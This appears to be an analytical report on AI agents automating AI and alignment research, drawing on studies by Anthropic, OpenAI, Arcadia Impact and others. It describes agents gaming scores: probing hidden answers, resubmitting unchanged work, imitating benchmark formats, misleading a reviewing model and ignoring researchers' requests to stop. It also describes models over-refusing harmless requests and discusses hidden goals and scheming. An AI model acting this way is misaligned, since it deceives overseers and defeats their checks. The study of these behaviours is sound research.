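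Nobody knew the answer to this problem in advance, but a candidate answer was easy to check because the jobs either crashed or didn't. If many of the open-ended tasks are like this, they belong near the top of Greenblatt's ranking, but Anthropic's post gives too few examples to tell. Engineers also choose what to give Claude, and over those six months they may have learned which problems it handles well. That would raise the success rate without any change in the model.

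Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It asked various models what they would do next, given only the work up to that point. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then decided whether the person or the model had made the better choice. The choices of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were rated better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

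Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had matched them. The company says this too, and uses the researchers' choices only as a fixed baseline for comparing models. With 129 moments, the standard error of each percentage is about four points, so the 13-point rise is around two standard errors of the difference if one treats the two results as independent. The rise is probably real, but it concerns single steps and depends on grading by a model from the same family.

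On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which according to Fortune would choose its own research questions and need less supervision.

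The main evidence for the intern is that agents succeed more often at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used a classifier to sort tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and from January to July success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could establish, leaving out those where the classifier was uncertain. Work that is hard to check is the most likely to be left out, so these results mostly cover the kind of work on which agents should do best. Even there, people had to step in on most of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range. That is compatible with a system working "under human direction", though the intern seems less independent than its name suggests.

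OpenAI also published data that approximate the order in which its researchers adopted agents for different kinds of work. It sorted the text agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, agents were producing more text in every phase, with especially notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text.

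Technical help from agents is easy to check because a fix to a broken system either works or doesn't. Staff now rely on it enough that fewer post in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

The sequence looks like the predicted one, with code first and planning last, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. A decision about what to work on might take a paragraph and the resulting code thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic describes the same division of labour and says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing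 dead ends.

Both companies benefit when customers and investors think their agents are capable, so their reports of what agents can't do are easier to believe than their reports of success. But OpenAI also says it wants to preserve human control over this research, so people may keep some decisions as a matter of policy, even where agents could make them well enough.

### Two research questions without a score

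In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do on research that has no score and no engineer to correct them, which company figures can't show. For what they call shadow evaluations, they found researchers who had written a paper but not yet made it public, gave the paper's central question to an agent, and asked the researchers to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

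They ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The question in the first was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second required a warning system for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The system had to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a model was becoming less accurate on new data, and to ignore harmless changes in the data.

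Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU time, its own computer and web access. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to another agent that saw only the finished paper and filled in a NeurIPS review form.

The original authors scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the warning-system paper 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection. They thought the data and experiments were badly chosen, the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and the writing was very hard to understand.

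The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found and fixed the problem. People intervened only to repair a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. In a poll that Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

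#### What went wrong

Both sets of authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but that the agents tested them on small data sets, many of them artificial or picked by hand, and gave up too soon. The agent working on the warning system considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no warning system of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

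A hypothetical example shows how weak such evidence is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the six approaches works, and that a small experiment would reveal a working approach only 30% of the time. If all six experiments fail, the chance that one of the approaches works falls only from 50% to 41% (0.35 / 0.85). The agent treated six such failures as if they had settled the question, though the results of its quick experiments mostly reflected their small size.

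The personality agent made the opposite mistake with the same result. It had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but the first gave some positive results, and the agent stopped exploring after five hours without properly trying the other two.

Both agents had feedback. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. For example, it noticed that the personality traits were hand-picked, which made the test unusually easy. The TabPFN paper and the reviewing agent also agreed that the failure of a few signals didn't show that no signal could work.

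The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but contained little of substance. Neither started over with a new approach, although each could have launched a fresh agent that had not seen the failed attempts. Part of the problem was that the reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They also put too much trust in the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

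This feedback arrived quickly, as test results did in the Bun port, but it was less useful to the agent. A failing test in Bun pointed to a specific fault, which an agent could usually repair without affecting much else. A reviewer's complaint that the data are too narrow points to a problem with the whole design, and fixing it takes a better experiment or a new idea. Only the test failures showed the agent what to do next, which is the property that Wei's fifth criterion is about.

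Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to use as a training signal, because the reviews repeatedly rejected papers that deserved rejection. But the researchers note that a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognize good work would require good papers.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with judgement or creativity. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected from NeurIPS without a review, and a program can easily count pages. The agents had known the rule but lost track of it during a run lasting several days. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. So agents can fail at work that is easy to check if they don't run the check.

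Log analysis found no significant reward hacking, meaning no attempt to hide or misrepresent results to make a paper more attractive. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

#### How far two papers can go

The graders may have been biased against the agents. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they might have preferred their own way of answering the question, and some of them were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. However, the faults were not subtle, the AI reviewers found many of them too, and the team has released its logs and reviews for others to check, except those for the paper that is still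 private.

The small sample of two papers is a bigger problem. Before the test, the median collaborator gave an agent's paper a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would still be rejected 49% of the time (0.7²). Two rejections are therefore consistent with both an agent that never succeeds and one that succeeds fairly often. The logs are more informative than the scores, because the same mistakes came up in every run.

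Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the warning-system experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent managed its budget badly in a new way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Like the earlier agents, it ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It did find a real data set to test its ideas on, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

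It is unclear how much the verdict depends on the models. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits what it can do in advanced AI research. Their trial runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off produced noticeably worse papers, so better reasoning helps. They doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their time and money unused.

### What the slower steps do to the pace

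The work that agents leave to people limits how much faster a whole job can go, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law.

Suppose an engineer used to spend half of each week writing code, a quarter reviewing it and a quarter deciding what to build (again, the numbers are invented). If agents do all the writing, the engineer's output can at most double, and review then takes up half of each week. At the old pace, merging eight times as much code would take two weeks of review every week. The eightfold rise Anthropic reports is therefore possible only if people spend much less time on each line or leave some of the reading to machines.

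At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it is merged. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third would be a real improvement.

Similar limits apply to research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, with computing power as another. The company ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

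How much this slows AI research depends on how much of the research needs good judgement. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Greenblatt partly agrees. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably, as long as people supplied the ideas.

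But he sees a limit where experiments are expensive. To get more out of each large experiment than the best human researchers do, an agent would need taste at least as good as theirs, which he thinks is at least several years away at the current rate. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving scores on well-defined problems. OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents write doesn't show this either, because it covers only the work researchers chose to hand over.

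## Experiments with agents on alignment problems that can be scored

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents research questions without a score. Anthropic has instead picked alignment problems where a program can score each attempt, and let teams of agents work on raising the score for days at a time. Its researchers published a study of one such problem in April 2026 and a study of ten more in August, both using Anthropic's own models as the agents.

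### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April study is about how to train a model that is better at a task than its supervisor. People may face this problem once AI systems produce work they can't reliably judge. Nobody can run the experiment with superhuman models yet, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) proposed using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

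*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers and measure its accuracy. They then have the teacher label examples and train a large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. This copy's accuracy is the ceiling, because it shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

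The student's score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has gained 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has gained 19.4 points and scores 0.97. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

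A student can beat its teacher because it may have learned to do the task in pretraining. The teacher's labels then mainly show it which task to do, and it can disregard some of the errors. But *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR falls steadily as the teacher gets weaker relative to the ceiling, and the gap between people and a superhuman model could be much wider than the gap between two small models in an experiment.

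A narrow gap causes a different problem by making PGR noisy. If the ceiling were only two points above the teacher, a random one-point change in the student's accuracy would move its PGR by 0.5.

### Nine agents against two researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two open models from Alibaba. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The gap between them is wide, and a training run takes less than two hours.

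The experiments use three tasks, each a choice between two options. In the first, the model predicts which of two chat replies people prefer. In the second, it classifies solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and in the third it does the same for programs. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it. For mathematics, the second set uses questions from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, and for code it uses harder problems.

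Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the teacher's high-confidence labels. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace and the code for the researchers' methods, and they shared a forum and a store of code. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents could do this any number of times.

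After five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, the best PGR was 0.97. The models and computing cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The result is impressive, but the comparison favored the agents. The two people put in 112 hours over seven days, assuming eight-hour days. They were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. The agents could also check their test score without limit, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test.

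One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated where the teacher was likely to be wrong, then corrected its labels using the student's own initial guesses. Another scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student internally grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues call the second method "alien", meaning people probably wouldn't have thought of it. They say that some directions they had expected to fail worked well, and that they spent far less time checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them.

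#### How much direction the agents needed

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. In a comparison run without these suggestions, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and reached almost three times the human score, which would put their PGR a little under 0.7.

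The agents did worse with more detailed direction. They did badly when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many of those ideas sounded sensible but didn't work. They also did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, because it led them to skip the small experiments they otherwise tended to run before committing to a full training run. Both findings come from development runs that Wen and colleagues didn't repeat at full scale.

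#### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

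The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The model's score on a test of helpfulness preferences rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method depends on the model clearly preferring one of two replies before training, and on Anthropic's data these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw the preferences out properly, because they had asked the model only for a one-letter answer, A or B, without letting it reason first.

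The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put this failure in its headline, saying that the results had vanished in production. The technical report identifies the method tested in production as the one that scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. So nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs on a production model. The trial shows that a method that works on the small-scale task can fail at full scale, but one trial of one method doesn't show how often.

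Some loss of this kind is normal even with perfect labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict people's preferences on one data set, tested them on another, and split the resulting shortfall into the part due to weak labels and the part that remains with correct labels. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 percentage points of the shortfall with ordinary weak-to-strong training and 0.23 with the best method. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the change of data set, which better weak-to-strong methods can't be expected to fix.

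### How the agents gamed the score

In the April study, agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer.
- On the code task, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Another grouped them by which AI model had probably written them, because some models were right more often than others.
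- Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting values, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing their predictions and watching how the score moved.

The aim was to learn how to supervise a model with a weak teacher, but the first two tricks made no use of the teacher. They would be good solutions if the aim were to judge mathematics and code. The PGR doesn't measure whether a method uses the teacher, because it depends only on the student's accuracy.

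Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours. The different test sets didn't expose the shortcuts on mathematics and code, because the same patterns held in the new problems. The agents therefore did their main work on the chat task, where the researchers had found no such shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new data sets, as they did with the two methods they transferred.

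### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that already have benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and making up facts. The agents had to modify a small open model, with between two and seven billion parameters, to reduce these behaviours.

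For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the team's results, then designed a training method. Training could use one H200 GPU for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the "safety gap" the method had closed. The gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so a method that raises a benchmark score from 40% to 85% closes three-quarters of it.

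The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. Closing half of each gap scores 50%, but closing 90% of two gaps and none of the third scores zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

Several other rules seem designed to prevent the April tricks. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and they never saw any test questions. They had to write up each method before seeing its result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also withheld one test per failure from the agents entirely. The table gives five examples.

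| Failure | What the agents were scored on | Withheld test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Questions, feedback and personal disputes where the user has a stated view | Longer conversations built on a false assumption |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | Three kinds of disguise | A different collection of disguises |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in data) | Hijacked tasks and a game about stealing passwords | An agent that uses tools |
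| Deception | Pressure to deny known facts or write disinformation | New reasons to deceive |
| Power seeking | Text adventure games and invented scenarios | Games the agents hadn't trained for |

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld tests. The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues used them on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

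A further check used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The trained models did better on almost every type of failure. Since the agents hadn't optimised for Petri in these runs, this is the strongest evidence that the improvement goes beyond the benchmarks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both generated the scenarios and judged the behaviour, so the audits could miss faults that Claude models fail to detect.

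#### Why one benchmark wasn't enough

Chen and colleagues also had agents optimize for a single benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one benchmark the agents hadn't used and widened the gap by 11.9% on another.

They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each with a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen was close to zero. A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing more requests of every kind, so a separate check rejected models that refused too many harmless ones. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted methods closed 28.6%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

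The same thing happened on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to improve a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once, scored by Petri. The best model that passed every check scored 21.6, which roughly means it closed a fifth of the gap on each behaviour. Another scored 48.0, more than twice as high, but failed the check on refusals because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 models the checks rejected, 69 had this fault.

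#### What the scores may hide

An agent's method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school arithmetic or following precise instructions. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but according to the appendix to the full report, instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely by chance, although some runs shared a starting model and so weren't fully independent.

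A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean better behaviour in the Petri audits either. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two failures by score and audited four from each list. On prompt injection, the untrained model was rated 8.7, where lower is better. A method from near the middle of the ranking reduced this to 2.5, and the top method reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, the middle method 5.4 and the top method 5.7. So the methods near the middle of the rankings already gave most of the benefit. The models may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or half an hour of training may not have been enough to make such small models much safer. Behaviour may also have kept improving, but too slowly to detect with only four methods for each failure.

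The winning score is also slightly inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. This effect is too small to account for gains of 26% or more, but it makes the order of the top few methods unreliable.

The version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

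### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants submitted 30 training methods for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The team implemented these methods and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

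The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, and they needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for six researchers' methods. The difference between the best entries was much smaller. Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal.

The comparison is uneven because the human researchers never saw their results. An agent whose first method failed on one benchmark could look at the score and try again, while a person in the same position got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human method passed the ability checks with a score above zero. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of feedback than for who has better ideas, and Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

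In their best ideas on deception, both the person and the agent trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent also paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. Agents generally refined published approaches. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

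In a separate test, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the April finding that starting directions help, but in April each agent had a different vague suggestion, while most of the August teams given an idea shared the same detailed one. All the August teams had also read a survey of human research first. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas on jailbreaks. The agents explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 methods.

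### Training a stronger model

In these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. AI companies may instead want a current model to help align its more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

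Sonnet 5 could change the training data but not the training method. It tested more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That data set had about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public data. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison favors Sonnet 5, because the production procedure had to deal with far more than the ten failures in the test. The measure also differed from the one in the main study, and because Sonnet 5 optimized directly for Petri, Petri could no longer act as an independent check. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so this is a mild test of whether a weaker model can align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether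 any of their improvements would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that production models go through.

### Cheating in the August study

After the main runs, Chen and colleagues had Claude models read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. They found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

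Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became a winning method. The stricter rules seem to have helped compared with April, though the studies also used different models and problems.

The count includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic thinks it found most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but like METR it warns that later models may not do so. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

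### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No outside group appears to have repeated either study, although Anthropic has released code for both. The closest independent evidence is *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three runs by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours, often producing a couple of hundred submissions, each scored on a hidden test.

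The first task was to teach a model to link invented groups of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then paused individual agents and asked them about their work. One had abandoned its own approach to copy a rival, and another had decided that the score was mostly noise and spent more than ten submissions exploiting the noise.

In the second run, agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then built harder tests for themselves and used them to find a method that worked. The Arcadia team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. The team attributes the success to the agents having no score left to improve, which freed them to pursue the purpose of the task.

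The third task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model scored each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had discovered that the judge was inconsistent and kept resubmitting the same text. When the researchers asked them to stop and do proper research, the agents mostly went back to their original instruction to raise the score. One agent did begin collecting real data after a restart, but returned to chasing the score when it lost first place. (The team notes that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged this behaviour.)

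These three cases come from one team, and none used Anthropic's tests, but they show that resubmitting work to exploit a noisy score also happens outside Anthropic's set-up. A commenter on the post describes the same habit in a hobby project, where 13 of an agent's 20 submissions differed only in their random starting values, even though he had said that a separate hidden test was what counted.

### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

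Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste.

Much of the August study supports them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents improved whatever score they were given, but whether the result was useful depended on how many benchmarks the score included and what the additional checks ruled out. Someone had to anticipate that a model could look safer by refusing every request.

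Both studies also relied on evaluation work that was mostly done already. The correct labels for weak-to-strong supervision came largely from existing data sets, and the August benchmarks came from dozens of earlier papers. Chen and colleagues still inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for each benchmark they considered. Neither study measured how long it takes to create a good evaluation for a failure that doesn't have one, so the size of the new bottleneck is unknown.

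Agents may eventually do some of this work themselves, as they did in Arcadia's second run, but for now they seem to need help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and agents creating benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also introduced a test called HackBench, on which current agents were not good enough at locating hacks. Similarly, METR found that none of the evaluations its agents designed were useful.

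Besides designing the score, someone has to work out what the agents did and whether it means anything. Arcadia's researchers found that agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on, and that people reading the logs tended to find what they already expected. Wen and colleagues could still follow their agents' methods, but they expect that optimizing only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

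Running experiments can also remain a bottleneck. In the main August study, 150 half-hour attempts would use about 75 GPU-hours for training. The week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model used eight GPUs for each of the twelve agents, about 16,000 GPU-hours in all. Fixing the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 would also take more experiments on the large model, rather than a better score on the small one.

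The claim about the bottleneck is therefore most convincing for problems that already have several good benchmarks and take little computing power to test. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly to avoid the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect where human judgement is flawed. They warn that other failures may have no benchmark, or may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that such slow tests could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

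## Why some alignment questions cannot be scored quickly

In Anthropic's August study, agents could work on deception because researchers had already built several benchmarks for it. But no benchmark tests whether a model that passes every honesty test has learned to be honest, or has learned a goal that leads to honest answers in tests and to something else in situations it hasn't met. A developer needs to know which is true before giving the model much power, but the fast checks that agents rely on can give the same results in both cases.

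### Three ways of judging alignment research

Carlsmith's essay of April 2025 helps to explain why agents will find some alignment questions harder to take over than others. Whether he calls research number-go-up work, normal science or conceptual research depends on how people can judge the result, whatever skills it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it belongs with normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. All three kinds occur in both capabilities and alignment research:

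| Kind of research | How people judge it | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Whether a metric improved | Lowering a model's error in predicting internet text | Lowering the rate of sycophancy or reward hacking |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Working out why a change to training helped | Testing whether auditors can find a goal that researchers planted in a model |
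| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Planning how to build far more capable AI | Arguing that a model is safe in situations nobody can test |

The ten failures in Anthropic's study had scores to raise. Carlsmith's examples of normal science include Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to write insecure code made them more broadly misaligned. Another is Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking but didn't remove it. Readers who doubt these interpretations can test them with further experiments.

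Carlsmith gives two reasons why people have judged normal science fairly well: experiments keep correcting their ideas, and people are good at checking mathematics. Fields with less access to experiments do worse. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists are limited in what they can do to a living brain. Alignment researchers can experiment more easily than either, because they can read and change the numbers inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Their experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments. That could change if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, which covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective, because researchers would then have to experiment with pretraining itself.

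In conceptual research, people have to act before any result can correct them. Carlsmith's examples include a proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018) to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and an analysis by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) of how training could give a model goals of its own. As AI has improved, researchers have become able to test some of these ideas.

Philosophy, politics and forecasting also rely mostly on argument, and Carlsmith thinks people in those fields have found it much harder to settle their disagreements. Alignment has this problem too. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, as saying that effective altruists (members of a movement that funds much AI safety work) had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano.

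Conceptual work might still automate early. Philosophers agree fairly well on which arguments are good even when they disagree about the answers, and an AI doing this work doesn't have to wait for experiments. In 2025, Carlsmith already thought models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs the right answer, and knowing that both sides argue well doesn't help much.

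### A goal that shows only in new situations

A model's hidden goal can be as ordinary as seeking approval. Suppose people train two models by marking their answers. One learns to tell the truth, and the other learns to say whatever the marker will accept. They give the same answers wherever the marker knows the truth, and differ only where the marker is wrong or can't tell. A test with a reliable answer key contains no such questions, so it can't distinguish the two models.

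How much a passed test should change someone's mind depends on how often each kind of model would pass:

odds of a hidden goal after the test = odds before × P(pass, if there is a hidden goal) / P(pass, if there isn't)

If models with and without a hidden goal both pass an honesty test 99% of the time, passing doesn't change the odds that a model has a hidden goal, however often the test is repeated. If models with a hidden goal passed half as often as those without one, a pass would halve the odds. An honesty test can therefore be quick, inexpensive and almost free of noise, and still provide no evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal.

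Researchers can try to measure how often a model with a hidden goal would pass a test by building a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a fault. Carlsmith mentions Marks and colleagues (2025), who examined whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Such an experiment shows how often a technique finds a goal that researchers planted, but they have to judge whether it would also find one that arose by accident in a more capable model. The question about hidden goals therefore involves all three kinds of research: raising a benchmark score, interpreting an experiment, and judging by argument alone whether the result would generalize.

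The evidence that would settle the question may also come late. Markers who can check the answers will catch the approval-seeking model if it makes things up, so the difference may appear only when people rely on the model for work they can't check. That could be months after release, or only in a more capable successor. The company needs an answer before release, and by the time the evidence arrives, it may have used the model to build the next one.

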